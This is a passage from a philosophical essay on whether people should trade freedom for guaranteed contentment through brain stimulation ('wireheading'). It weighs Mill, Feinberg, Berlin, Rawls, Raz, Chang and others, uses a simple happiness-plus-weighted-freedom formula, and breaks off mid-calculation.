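Mill argues for leaving people alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what she chose desirable, or at least bearable, and because people usually do best when they pursue their own good in their own way. Someone who sells herself into slavery makes one such choice and can't make another. If she is still a slave ten years later, that doesn't show that slavery suits her, because she can't leave. Mill concludes that a principle meant to protect freedom can't give anyone a right to be "free not to be free."

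That line rests mainly on the argument about evidence, though it sounds like a point of logic, and the argument applies to wireheads too. A woman who could resign from her job but doesn't shows every day that she can bear it. A wirehead who holds the switch also keeps the current on every day, but if the current is absorbing enough, she would do so whether or not she had chosen well, so it isn't evidence that she did. A hedonist will object that a life in which she always feels wonderful must suit her. That may be true, but it is an argument about what is good for her rather than an appeal to her choice.

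Mill thought his reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He cites the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that agreements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill adds that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of any agreement that isn't about money. By this standard, someone could commit to a year of stimulation but not to a lifetime of it.

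### Feinberg's objection: the choice is hers

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, argues that discussions of this question confuse freedom with sovereignty. A person's freedom consists of the options open to her, while her sovereignty is her right to decide what happens in her own life. Freedom is one good among many, and rational people often trade a lot of it for other goods, including "simple contentment". A person's sovereignty includes the right to make that trade.

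Feinberg compares people to nations. Suppose the Canadian parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and the Soviet Union prevented it by threatening to invade. Canada could complain that the threat had violated its independence, even though the threat had preserved it. Similarly, an adult may agree to a treatment that permanently closes off some of her choices for the sake of something she values more. Nobody else may stop her, even if she is making a mistake.

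A person can freely give up her freedom only if her choice is voluntary and fully informed. According to the philosopher Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepts that the law may prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is not substantially voluntary. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man in a deep but temporary depression makes a friend promise to do something and to ignore any later change of mind. The friend should let him withdraw the request once he has recovered and thought it over. Some of the people most attracted to a permanent implant would presumably be in a similar state. A waiting period would help, and so would a short trial if it didn't create a craving.

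Feinberg also points out that the law doesn't punish anyone for living like a slave. It only refuses to enforce a slavery contract, so a person who wants to obey a master for life can do so, and can leave if she changes her mind. Enforcement would involve manhunts, bringing runaways back in irons and prosecuting anyone who helped them. These are good reasons not to enforce the contract, and none depends on protecting the slave from herself.

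Feinberg's reasons for banning slavery contracts don't carry over to wireheading, because an implant that nobody can remove needs no police to enforce it. A government that agreed with Mill would have to ban the operation or require an off switch, and either would interfere with people more than declining to enforce a contract does. Someone who accepts the ban on slavery contracts for Feinberg's reasons could therefore still oppose a ban on permanent implants.

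In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) defends the ban on slavery contracts on different grounds. He distinguishes "shallow" autonomy, which is making the particular choices one wants, from "deep" autonomy, which is reflecting on how to live and directing one's life accordingly. He argues that deep autonomy matters more, so the state may block a shallow choice that would end it. He adds that people have a right to rule themselves because their brains give them the capacity to do so. Signing a contract doesn't change a person's brain, so someone who sells herself into slavery still has that right.

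The argument is less secure for an implant, because an implant can change what a brain is able to do. A woman would presumably keep her right to self-rule if the current only suppressed her capacity to reflect and the capacity returned when the current stopped, but the right would lose its basis if the current destroyed that capacity. The choice can also come from deep reflection. A woman of seventy may have thought for years about what makes a life worth living and concluded that it is happiness. When she asks for the implant, she is directing her life by her deepest values, and anyone who stops her overrides her self-rule now to preserve it for later. We can't use the distinction between deep and shallow autonomy to decide whether her present or later self-rule should take priority.

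Feinberg's view is hard to reject for an adult like her, but it establishes only that the decision is hers, not whether she would be right to make it.

### The wirehead who wants nothing else

Suppose she goes ahead and reports that she is perfectly content and wants nothing else. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes people who escape frustration by giving up the desires they can't satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhist sages have done. He compares this to a man with a wounded leg who, instead of trying to heal the wound, cuts off the leg and trains himself to want nothing that requires one. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, reads Berlin as treating such renunciation as a form of sour grapes that makes people "free" only metaphorically.

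If being free just meant not being frustrated, a master could free his slaves by making them enjoy slavery. In a later introduction to the essay, Berlin conceded that his original account of liberty had allowed this. He revised it so that a person's freedom depends on how many options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them. On the revised account, a wirehead's contentment doesn't make her freer.

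A wirehead whose front door is unlocked is still free to leave, but she can't get herself to choose to. Feinberg describes a similar case, an alcoholic at a party who is free to refuse a drink and wishes he would, but finds himself accepting it. His option to act is open, but his option to choose is closed. Feinberg pictures the mind as a network of railway tracks on which some switches are locked. The wirehead differs from the alcoholic in that she doesn't mind being unable to choose otherwise.

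A wirehead is also less secure than a Stoic. In Berlin's account, a tyrant has no hold over a man who no longer cares about his property, his liberty or his family. The wirehead doesn't care about these either, but her happiness depends entirely on the current, and whoever supplies it can cut it off.

The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to the options he has. He didn't decide to stop wanting grapes, and doesn't realise why he stopped. Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's desires, which can be compatible with autonomy. So a woman who chose the wire because she wanted to want less is unlike the fox. A lonely woman who had no hope of friendship, came to think friendship was overrated and then accepted the wire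 would be much more like him.

Elster also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again. One could test a wirehead in the same way by offering her a good job or a reunion with her sister. But if the current made her indifferent to everything else, she would turn these down, so the current would have to be off during the test.

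The economist Amartya Sen, writing about poverty, argued that people in desperate circumstances often learn to want very little and to enjoy small mercies, so asking them how satisfied they are can hide how deprived they are. One of his examples was a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen proposed judging how people are doing by their "capabilities", or what they are able to do and be. By that standard, a wirehead who can't keep up a friendship or plan her week is badly off, even if she says she is satisfied.

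Sen gives a good reason not to take reports of satisfaction at face value, but a hedonist can reply that a labourer who tells an interviewer he can't complain may not feel much pleasure, whereas the wirehead feels wonderful. To show that she is badly off, Sen must also claim that being able to do things is good for people apart from how it makes them feel, which a hedonist denies.

### How the wire differs from an upbringing

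Nobody chooses her first desires. Parents and teachers get a girl to enjoy football, prayer or the idea of having children long before she can judge any of these for herself. If preferences shaped by other people didn't count, hardly anybody's preferences would.

Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) argue in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* that an electrode's direct action on the brain matters only because it often makes people passive. A patient in talking therapy has to take part and can accept or reject suggestions, while stimulation may change what she wants without her doing anything. Even so, they argue that stimulation can sometimes increase her autonomy. If she has decided to eat but her compulsion to diet is too strong, a current that weakened the compulsion would let her carry out her decision.

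Toddlers don't have much say in their upbringing either, so passivity can't be the whole difference between upbringing and wireheading. It is more useful to compare what people can do afterwards. A girl whose parents raise her to be a farmer may discover that she hates getting up at five, meet people who live differently and move to the city. Her parents also taught her to talk and think, and she can use both skills to criticise the life they planned for her. A wirehead would be equally content with any life, so nothing she experienced could give her a reason to complain.

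An influence passes this test if people can still question it, whether it comes from an electrode or a parent. Some upbringings are little better than wireheading by this standard. The conditioning in *Brave New World* fails, and so does a sect's practice of teaching children to be terrified of their own doubts. A device that improved a woman's mood but left her able to notice that her life was going badly would pass.

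### Four ways to end up on the wire

The losses depend on who made the decision and whether anyone can undo it. The table applies to a current strong enough to stop people from running their own lives.

| How it happened | Interference | Domination | Opportunities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chose it and can reverse it | None | Avoidable if she controls the switch | Still there, but unused | Lost while the current is on |
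| She chose it and can't reverse it | None, since she agreed | Likely, since she depends on others for good | Lost for good | Used once, then lost for good |
| Her parents chose it | Yes, before she could object | Yes, by her parents and then the operator | Lost before she could use them | Never develops |
| Someone imposed it on her | Yes | Yes | Lost for as long as the operator decides | Taken from her |

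Suppose a person chooses wireheading and can reverse it. If she can still form the wish to stop, this is a bit like a very long holiday, and both Mill and Feinberg could allow it. A working off switch doesn't guarantee that she can form that wish, because that depends on how the electrical current affects her.

If a person chose irreversible wireheading and understood what she was doing, Mill would object and Feinberg would not. But wireheading differs from slavery in a way that should worry Feinberg's supporters. Feinberg admits that if a voluntary slave came to regret the bargain, holding him to it might be inhumane, and other people might rightly release him out of pity. A wirehead doesn't regret anything and isn't suffering, so nobody will feel that pity for her, and she will never find out if she made a mistake.

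A young child cannot consent to being wired, and her parents' consent is a poor substitute. In *On Liberty*, Mill held that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns but not when they act for somebody else, and he complained that people treat children as if they were literally part of their father. Feinberg thinks parents have a duty to keep as many of a child's central options open as possible until she can choose between them. All parents close off some options, for example by raising a child in one language or one town, but parents who wired her from birth would close off nearly all of them.

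Parents who raise a child on the wire might sincerely say that they had given her the happiest possible life. It is also odd to say that she had lost her autonomy, since she never had any. But growing up on the wire may prevent her from ever becoming someone who could decide to live without it, whereas if she grew up without it, she could still ask for it at twenty. She may have an unhappy childhood if her parents wait, but ordinary treatment for unhappiness would leave the decision about the wire to her.

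Parents can also limit a child's choices by choosing the wire for themselves. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020) argues that the world people build shapes which lives are possible for later generations, and that people need a "freedom to be off". If nearly all the adults in a town were wireheads, a girl without an implant would have few teachers, friends or employers, so she wouldn't have much of a choice even if everyone left her alone.

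Imposed wireheading is the worst case, because the person loses every kind of freedom without having agreed to lose any. Berlin quotes Kant's protest that "Nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way". Berlin argues that reformers who condition people for their own good treat them as material to mould, not as people with purposes of their own. The victims' later thanks would not excuse the operator, since the current could have produced the gratitude too.

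It is harder to say whether anyone may force wireheads to be free again. Feinberg imagines people dragging a man against his will from a police state to a liberal democracy. He has more options there, but they have still violated his right to run his own life. Switching off an implant that someone forced on a woman is different, because it gives back a decision that was taken from her. If she had chosen the implant and asked in advance that nobody ever turn it off, anyone who did so would be much more like the people in Feinberg's example.

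### Why a right to leave may not help

A right to leave usually protects people in two ways. Employees who hate their jobs can resign, and this gives their employers some reason to treat them well. Neither protection works if the job takes away the wish to resign. Even if every wirehead had a legal right to stop at any time, an operator who neglected them would have no reason to fear that anyone would stop.

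The American patient who controlled her own thalamic stimulator could stop whenever she liked, but her family still had to push her to get help. Maslen and colleagues warn that a patient's control over her device doesn't show that she approves of what it does to her. Stimulation of reward areas can strongly motivate people to continue something they don't value.

*On Liberty* suggests a remedy. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, they may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will collapse, they should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking. A wirehead would often be in such a state. Other people could therefore interrupt the current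 long enough for her to think, without claiming to know what she ought to decide.

Before the operation, a woman could ask for reviews like those Glannon wanted for the Dutch patient, and tell her doctors to turn off the current once a year however much she protested. Odysseus makes a similar arrangement in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures people to their deaths, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to untie him. Feinberg thinks the sailors are right to obey his first order and not the later ones, because he gives those under a spell.

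If the current stayed off for only an hour, she would be deciding in the middle of withdrawal, so the break might have to last for weeks. The current should stay off unless she asked to have it back, because otherwise people who were too apathetic to answer would stay on it by default. The person who asks whether she wants it back should not make money from her answer. If she spent one month in every twelve without the current, she would no longer have hedonic stability, so she would have to give up part of the guarantee to check that she still wanted the rest.

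### Which answer should count

Scheduled interruptions help only if the doctors know what to do with the answers. Maslen and colleagues imagine a patient with anorexia who welcomes the changes in her desires while the stimulator is on and asks for more. When the effects wear off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. They recommend looking at how stable her preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation. In their view, nobody has justified the assumption that the stimulated patient is the real one because she wants to get better.

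Leentjens and his colleagues considered their patient with Parkinson's disease competent only when the stimulation was off, because the stimulation made him manic. It is less obvious which state a wirehead should decide in, since she may have no delusions while in bliss and may not be thinking clearly while in withdrawal.

Her doctors would do better to judge her reasoning than her mood. They could ask her what her life would be like without the current and what would change her mind. If nothing could change it while the current is on, her contentment then is poor evidence of what she values. If she can think only about the current when it is off, they should wait longer before asking again. If she reasons well without it and still asks for it back year after year, it would be hard to deny that the wish is her own.

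She might also reason well in both states and give opposite answers. No test of competence could settle that case, so someone would have to decide which of her values should count.

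## Whether a list of terminal values can settle the trade-off

One way to decide which of a person's values should count is to list the things worth having for their own sake. The American philosopher William Frankena drew up an unusually long list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), it includes pleasure, happiness, contentment, knowledge, beauty, love, achievement, adventure and freedom.

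If freedom is on the list of terminal values, the happiest future is not necessarily the best one, so the simplest argument for guaranteed contentment fails. Even happy people lose something when they give up a terminal value, and more happiness doesn't automatically make up for it. For example, a widower may be very happy in his second marriage and still have lost his first wife. The philosopher James Griffin calls this feature of some losses "irreplaceability".

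But he may also have been right to remarry. An irreplaceable loss can be worth accepting, and a critic of guaranteed contentment has to explain why the loss it involves isn't. Yudkowsky and Ord disagree about whether anything besides happiness belongs on a list of terminal values, but even if Yudkowsky is right, that doesn't settle the choice between the two futures.

### How much freedom is worth

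Suppose that the value of a life depends only on happiness and freedom:

value = happiness + w × freedom.

Suppose the value of a life is its happiness plus w times its freedom, where happiness runs from 0 to 10, freedom runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on freedom. A free life with happiness 6 and freedom 1 is worth 6 + w. A wirehead's life with happiness 9 and freedom 0 is worth 9.

| Weight on freedom (w) | Free life | Wirehead's life | Better life |
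|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 9 | Wirehead's |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | Wirehead's |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Equally good |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | Free |

The verdict changes at w = 3, but freedom has value for its own sake in every row, since w is always above zero. Calling freedom a terminal value implies only that w is positive, and the choice depends on how large w is.

On these scales, w is the number of points of happiness that would make up for losing all of one's freedom. The turning point equals the difference in happiness divided by the difference in freedom, so it also depends on how happy free people are. If they had a happiness of 2, w would have to be above 7 for the free life to be better, but if they had a happiness of 8, it would only have to be above 1. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about which life is better because they have different expectations of how happy free people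 would be.

The exact weight given to freedom, w, matters less when there is a middle option between the wire and an ordinary free life. Suppose that raising people's hedonic set points gave them a happiness of 8 and reduced their freedom slightly, to 0.9. That life would be better than the wirehead's if w were above about 1.1, and better than the ordinary free life if w were below 20. Someone who set w at 2 and someone who set it at 15 would therefore both choose it.

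Adding the two values together is an assumption, and people who agree on the list can still disagree about how to combine the things on it. One could multiply happiness by freedom instead, which makes the free life worth 6 and the wirehead's life worth nothing. That fits the thought that a good life needs both. But it implies that a wirehead in bliss is no better off than one who feels nothing, which is hard to believe if pleasure is good in itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so he would have objected to any simple formula.

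Experiments so far can't fill the gap. They have measured what people would pay to keep one small choice, while w concerns the loss of nearly all their choices. Even a perfect measurement would show only how much people care about freedom, which could be too much or too little.

### Does freedom always come first?

Someone could avoid having to find w by holding that no gain in happiness ever justifies a loss of freedom. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever the other letters are. Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes the definition by the American political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that such an ordering "avoids, then, having to balance principles at all".

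Rawls gave lexical priority to a set of basic liberties, including freedom of speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. A society may restrict these only for the sake of liberty itself. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, illustrates how strict this rule is with a law against preaching asceticism. If the preachers were persuasive, people would produce and trade less, leaving less money to redistribute to the poor. Rawls's rule forbids the law however much the poor would gain from it.

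The same rule would presumably forbid a government from wireheading its citizens. But it governs institutions, and it doesn't imply that a person who chooses the wire for herself has made a mistake. That would follow only if the priority extended to all the freedom in a person's own life. She would then have to choose a life with a happiness of 1 and a freedom of 1 over one with a happiness of 9 and a freedom of 0.99. Nobody who takes a job or has children lives by such a rule. The philosopher Brian Barry called even Rawls's narrower version "outlandishly extreme".

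Taylor finds a recurring mistake in Rawls's defence of the rule and calls it the "inference fallacy". Rawls argues, for example, that equal liberties support people's self-respect and that self-respect is extremely important. This is a good reason to give the liberties high priority, but not absolute priority. A ban on Holocaust denial that applied equally to everybody would restrict speech a little without making anyone a second-class citizen. People make the same mistake when they argue that freedom matters enormously and conclude that no amount of happiness could outweigh it.

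Taylor thinks another of Rawls's arguments avoids the fallacy, but that Rawls left it "radically incomplete", and he tries to finish it. The argument is that free people see themselves as able to revise their current aims, and their highest interest is in keeping that ability. A woman may be devoted to her religion at thirty and leave it at forty, so she has a reason to protect her ability to reconsider ahead of anything she currently wants.

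The argument that freedom matters because it lets people reconsider their aims fits the case against wireheading well, since a wirehead loses that ability. It also explains why freedom might take priority over happiness, because pursuing happiness is one of the aims a person might revise. But the argument depends on a view of people, derived from Kant, that a hedonist has no reason to accept. A person might also reconsider her aims and decide that she no longer needs the ability to revise them.

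At most, the argument supports a limited priority for freedom. Griffin describes a relation called "discontinuity", in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. One could hold that having enough freedom to reconsider one's life outranks any amount of happiness, while further freedom trades off against happiness. This is much more believable than putting all freedom first, but it is still harsh on people whose free lives are terrible. The Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease gave up his judgement to be able to get out of bed, and it would be hard to tell him that no amount of relief could have justified it. If the priority applies only to people who aren't suffering too much, someone has to decide how much is too much, which means weighing freedom against happiness.

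Happiness could also take strict priority over freedom. On that view, freedom would still be on the list of terminal values, but it would only break ties between equally happy lives, so everyone should choose the wire.

### When neither future seems better

A person might compare the two futures carefully and conclude that neither is better. She might also suspect that any number for w would be made up.

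The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if they can't be ranked at all. The ancient Greeks had no unit that exactly measured both the side and the diagonal of a square, but they knew the diagonal was longer. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to someone's well-being, though the achievement clearly adds more. So the lack of a common unit is an objection to the formula, but it doesn't prevent anyone from judging that one future is better than another.

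The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in his terms. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better. But it doesn't seem to, so they can't be equally good.

This "small improvement argument" also applies to the two futures. Suppose someone can't say whether the free life or the wirehead's life is better. Raising the wirehead's happiness from 9 to 9.1 probably won't help her decide. If she is judging correctly, neither life is better, and they aren't equally good either.

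Raz thinks reason then permits either choice. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options can still be compared, because they may be "on a par" rather than better, worse or equally good. Options on a par differ in value, unlike equally good ones, but the difference favours neither.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. Her argument uses an imagined series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. One could likewise start with a barely content wirehead, whose life is clearly worse than a happy free life, and raise her happiness a little at a time. If Chang is right, the two lives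 would stay comparable at every step. Critics dispute the argument because similar reasoning would show that a man with no hair isn't bald, since losing one hair never seems to make someone bald.

Others think these cases are merely vague, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Suppose that any w from 2 to 5 is acceptable in the formula and that there is no fact about which is correct. The free life is then worth from 8 to 11, depending on the weight used. A wirehead with a happiness of 9 is neither definitely better off nor definitely worse off, and the same is true at 9.1. But a wirehead with a happiness of 7 is worse off on every acceptable weight, while one with a happiness of 12, if the scale is open-ended, is better off on all of them.

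Whichever philosophical account is right, a much larger or smaller gain in happiness could settle the choice between two futures, even if neither is better at one level of happiness. The small improvement argument therefore doesn't support the much stronger claim that freedom and happiness are incomparable in general.

Raz also has an argument that doesn't start from a close comparison. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion, so anyone willing to name a price can't have that kind of relationship. Perhaps people who value freedom must likewise refuse to weigh it against other goods. Chang rejects Raz's argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*.

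This would explain why talk of exchange rates can feel offensive, but it wouldn't show that choosing the wire is a mistake. Raz doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, and he accepts that someone who takes the money may have a fulfilling life of another kind. People who value freedom are also generally willing to trade it. They sign employment contracts and take out mortgages, and nobody infers that they don't care about freedom.

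Some writers list terminal values without ranking them. According to the philosopher Robert Koons, the natural law theorists Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle recognise seven or eight basic goods, including knowledge, play, friendship and "practical reasonableness", and hold that none is better than another. Their list doesn't include pleasure, so the theory gives a reason to reject a life of pleasure alone. It would help much less in choosing between a friendly but conformist community and a lonelier but more independent life.

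If two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can choose between them by committing herself to one. She creates a new reason to choose a free life by putting her will behind its independence. She can also "drift" into an option because it is easier or will please her parents, without standing behind it. This is an attractive account of how people choose careers and spouses. But a woman could commit herself to happiness just as sincerely, and her commitment would give her neighbour no reason to be wireheaded. Humanity has no single will that could make the commitment for everyone.

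### How to tell whether freedom is a terminal value

Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. He applied the test to pleasure. If pleasure were the only good, a world with nothing but pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty, which Moore found absurd.

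His world of pure pleasure closely resembles guaranteed contentment, and many people will share his reaction. But the richer world in his comparison has only *slightly* less pleasure, so anyone who gives the other goods even a small weight will prefer it. The comparison therefore can't show that those goods would outweigh a large gain in happiness.

If people directed their own lives but enjoyed nothing, knew nothing and loved nobody, it is hard to see what would be good about their freedom, or even what they would be choosing between. A moment of pleasure is easier to imagine in isolation, and it still seems good. Testing values in isolation therefore appears to favour the hedonist.

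But Moore's isolation test may be the wrong test. Moore assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must get its value from its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, discusses philosophers who deny this. One of them, Shelly Kagan, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People may value the pen for its own sake because of its history, though in isolation it would be an ordinary pen.

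Langton (2007) separates two questions: whether something has its value in itself or gets it from another source, and whether we value it as an end or as a means. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, considers whether some things are good as ends because people take an interest in them. Freedom could similarly be worth having for its own sake, but only in a life that contains other things to care about. Moore's test removes all of those other things. A fairer test keeps the rest of the life the same and removes only the freedom.

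A sceptic might still say that freedom only feels like a terminal value because it is so useful. It makes almost everything else easier to get, so people rarely need to ask what it is for, and it can come to feel like an end in itself. The sceptic may add that freedom is too complicated an idea for evolution to have built into the brain, and that evolution could more easily have given people a dislike of feeling trapped. In that case, people value the *feeling* of being free for its own sake, and a device could supply that feeling along with the happiness.

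If a man fights furiously to stay out of a dungeon, that is weak evidence against the sceptic, because a dungeon would also deprive him of decent food, his friends and his work. A better test would be to offer him a comfortable prison with all of these and ask whether he would still mind being unable to leave. If he would, he values something beyond the usual benefits of freedom, though it might only be the feeling of being free.

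The case in which a hidden manipulator makes a woman's decisions is a better test, because she feels free but is not. Anyone who thinks this makes her life worse cares about more than the feeling of freedom, though some of the outrage may come from suspecting that the manipulator will do something worse.

The argument from evolution is less convincing, because a terminal value doesn't have to be innate. People come to love a particular child, language or football club for its own sake.

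Happiness is useful too, since cheerful people find it easier to make friends and get things done. But it is easier to imagine happiness without its uses than freedom without its uses. Most people would take a painkiller for an hour of agony even if the agony would do no damage and they would forget it afterwards, and they could name no further purpose for the relief. Feeling good, or at least not feeling terrible, passes the test for a terminal value more clearly than freedom does.

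This advantage doesn't extend to everything people call happiness. When people judge that their lives are going well, they usually want the judgement to be true. If a man learned that his satisfaction came from a chip, and that his marriage and business had collapsed, he might stop valuing the satisfaction. So it's open to doubt whether this part of happiness is a terminal value, just as it is with freedom. Being surer that pleasure is a terminal value also doesn't mean that pleasure matters more.

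### When the choice changes the values

Suppose a woman gives freedom a weight of 4. By her own values, the free life is worth 10 and the wire 9, so she refuses the wire. If somebody wires her anyway, she may stop caring about freedom. Her weight for freedom would then be 0, the free life would be worth 6 to her and the wire still 9, and she would be glad she was wired. Both answers follow from the formula, and the list of terminal values doesn't determine which weight to use.

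One argument favours a person's current values over those she would have after wireheading. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) observes that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. A mother who would neglect her child if she were wireheaded has this reason to refuse. She would approve of the change afterwards, but that would not help the child.

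Later approval is also too easy to produce to justify a change. If it were enough, any change would be justified as long as it made people like the result. That would include using a device to make people enjoy cruelty or adore whoever installed it.

But present values can't always be decisive. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. If present values were always decisive, he should choose the agony. Sensible people also accept changes to their values. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, and expects to come to value the child for its own sake. She may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way, in which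 case her present values support the change.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises two further difficulties. In her best-known example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand what it is like until you try. Because you can't imagine the experience, you can't use your present values to judge how good it would be. The experience would also change what you care about. Going by your present preferences would ignore those of the person who has to live with the decision, but going by your later ones would mean deferring to someone whose values you don't yet share.

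The first difficulty is less serious for guaranteed contentment, because the thought experiment stipulates that the wirehead will be happy, and a brief trial could give a person some idea of what that is like. The second difficulty applies in full. Paul suggests that people can choose such a change because they want to discover who they will become. That may be a good reason to have a child, but it is not a good reason to get a wire that makes every day feel the same.

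The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that a person's past and future selves should count as well as her present one, and proposes taking a weighted average of what they value. In a simplified version, the woman could average her present weight on freedom, 4, with her later weight, 0. The average is above 3 only if her present self counts for more than three quarters of the total. If every year of her life counted equally and she had fifty years on the wire ahead of her, the average would fall well below 3. The method is fairer than ignoring her future self, but it replaces one unknown number with another, namely how much each self should count.

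A wirehead would be content whatever she had given up, so the woman has a better reason than a new parent to discount her later values. This undermines her later approval as evidence that she chose well, but she would still be happy, and anyone who values happiness has to count that in favour of the wire.

### What it means to call a value terminal

People who call freedom a terminal value may be describing what someone wants, what she would want after careful reflection, or what is good regardless of what anyone wants.

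| What makes a value terminal | What determines its weight | If two people give different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants it for its own sake | How much she wants it | Both can be right about themselves |
| She would want it for its own sake on reflection | How much she would then want it | Either can be mistaken, but reflection may not bring them together |
| It is good whatever anyone wants | A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's wants | At least one is mistaken, unless more than one weight is reasonable |

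If terminal values are psychological facts, then w is one too, and a good enough psychologist could discover it. The psychologist might use it to predict whether a woman would accept the wire, but couldn't use it to tell her whether she should care less about freedom, because on this reading no amount of caring about freedom counts as too much.

This reading also makes it hard to explain what people are arguing about. If "freedom matters more than happiness" just reports the speaker's own attitude, the Savage and Mustapha Mond can both be telling the truth about themselves. Moore made this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson replied that moral judgements express feelings rather than report them. Two people's feelings can conflict, as when one cheers for a team and the other boos, even though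 neither has said anything false. Moore briefly conceded that this view might be as good as his own, then changed his mind and said he couldn't imagine why he had considered it. Even if Stevenson is right, his view only explains why people argue and doesn't settle who should win.

Suppose instead that terminal values are what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. She could then be wrong about her values. She might discover that she wanted only the feeling of freedom, or that she had underrated happiness because she had never had much of it. This is probably the best reading for someone making her own decision, because it gives her a reason to think harder without requiring her to defer to anyone else.

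Wireheading makes it especially hard for a person to choose with full knowledge of the options, which seems to include knowing what the current feels like. Trying a strong current may change her values instead of informing them, but if she doesn't try it, she is judging a life she has never felt. A mild or short trial might give her some information without overwhelming her, but she couldn't be sure that a permanent current would feel the same.

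If values are objective, w has a correct value or range, and people can be mistaken about it even after long reflection. Moore thought that goodness was objective and argued that it wasn't the same as pleasure. People who agree that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so "good" can't just mean "pleasant". This argument doesn't favour freedom over happiness, because it works equally well against freedom. People can agree that someone chose her life freely and still ask whether her choosing it was good. A hedonist can also accept that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning and still claim that only pleasure is good.

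An objective reading also leaves open what kind of goodness is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one might wish he were less healthy. Freedom could likewise have little weight in each person's well-being but a lot in the value of the world as a whole.

Objective value can allow reasonable disagreement. Some philosophers hold that the good is whatever it is fitting to value, and Rabinowicz uses this idea to explain parity. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and the two are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. A cautious woman who chooses the wire and an independent one who refuses it might then both be choosing well.

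When people differ, letting each of them decide is the obvious compromise, and it works on all three readings as long as one person's decision doesn't limit another's. But it makes people responsible for running their own lives at least until they have chosen, so it isn't neutral. It also works less well when so many people choose the wire that the rest can no longer live as they want to. And it is impossible if a society has to choose one permanent future for everyone. Some people's weighting of freedom would then be applied to others who reasonably weighed it differently.

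## Choosing between a certain happiness and an uncertain freedom

A free life may go well or badly, and nobody knows which in advance. Suppose guaranteed contentment would give Nora a happiness of 7 out of 10. A free life would give her 9 if it went well and 3 if it went badly. These outcomes are equally likely, so her expected happiness in a free life is 6.

If Nora cares only about happiness and goes by averages, she should choose contentment, which scores one point higher. If she also cares about freedom, her free life is worth 6 + w on average, where w is the weight on freedom from the earlier formula, so she should stay free if w is above 1.

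These numbers are only illustrative, and changing them could change the verdict. If the chance of a bad life were one in three, the free life would average 7, equal in happiness to the certain one. In uncertain freedom nobody can reliably estimate the odds, so Nora would have to guess.

### Living freely first

Nora may be able to live freely first and enter contentment only if her life goes badly. If she found out immediately how her life would go, she would have an even chance of staying free at 9 or switching to contentment at 7. Her expected happiness would be 8, compared with 7 if she entered contentment now, so even a pure hedonist, who gives freedom no value of its own, should wait.

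Finding out usually takes time. If Nora spends a fraction f of her life in a bad spell before she switches, her average happiness over that life is

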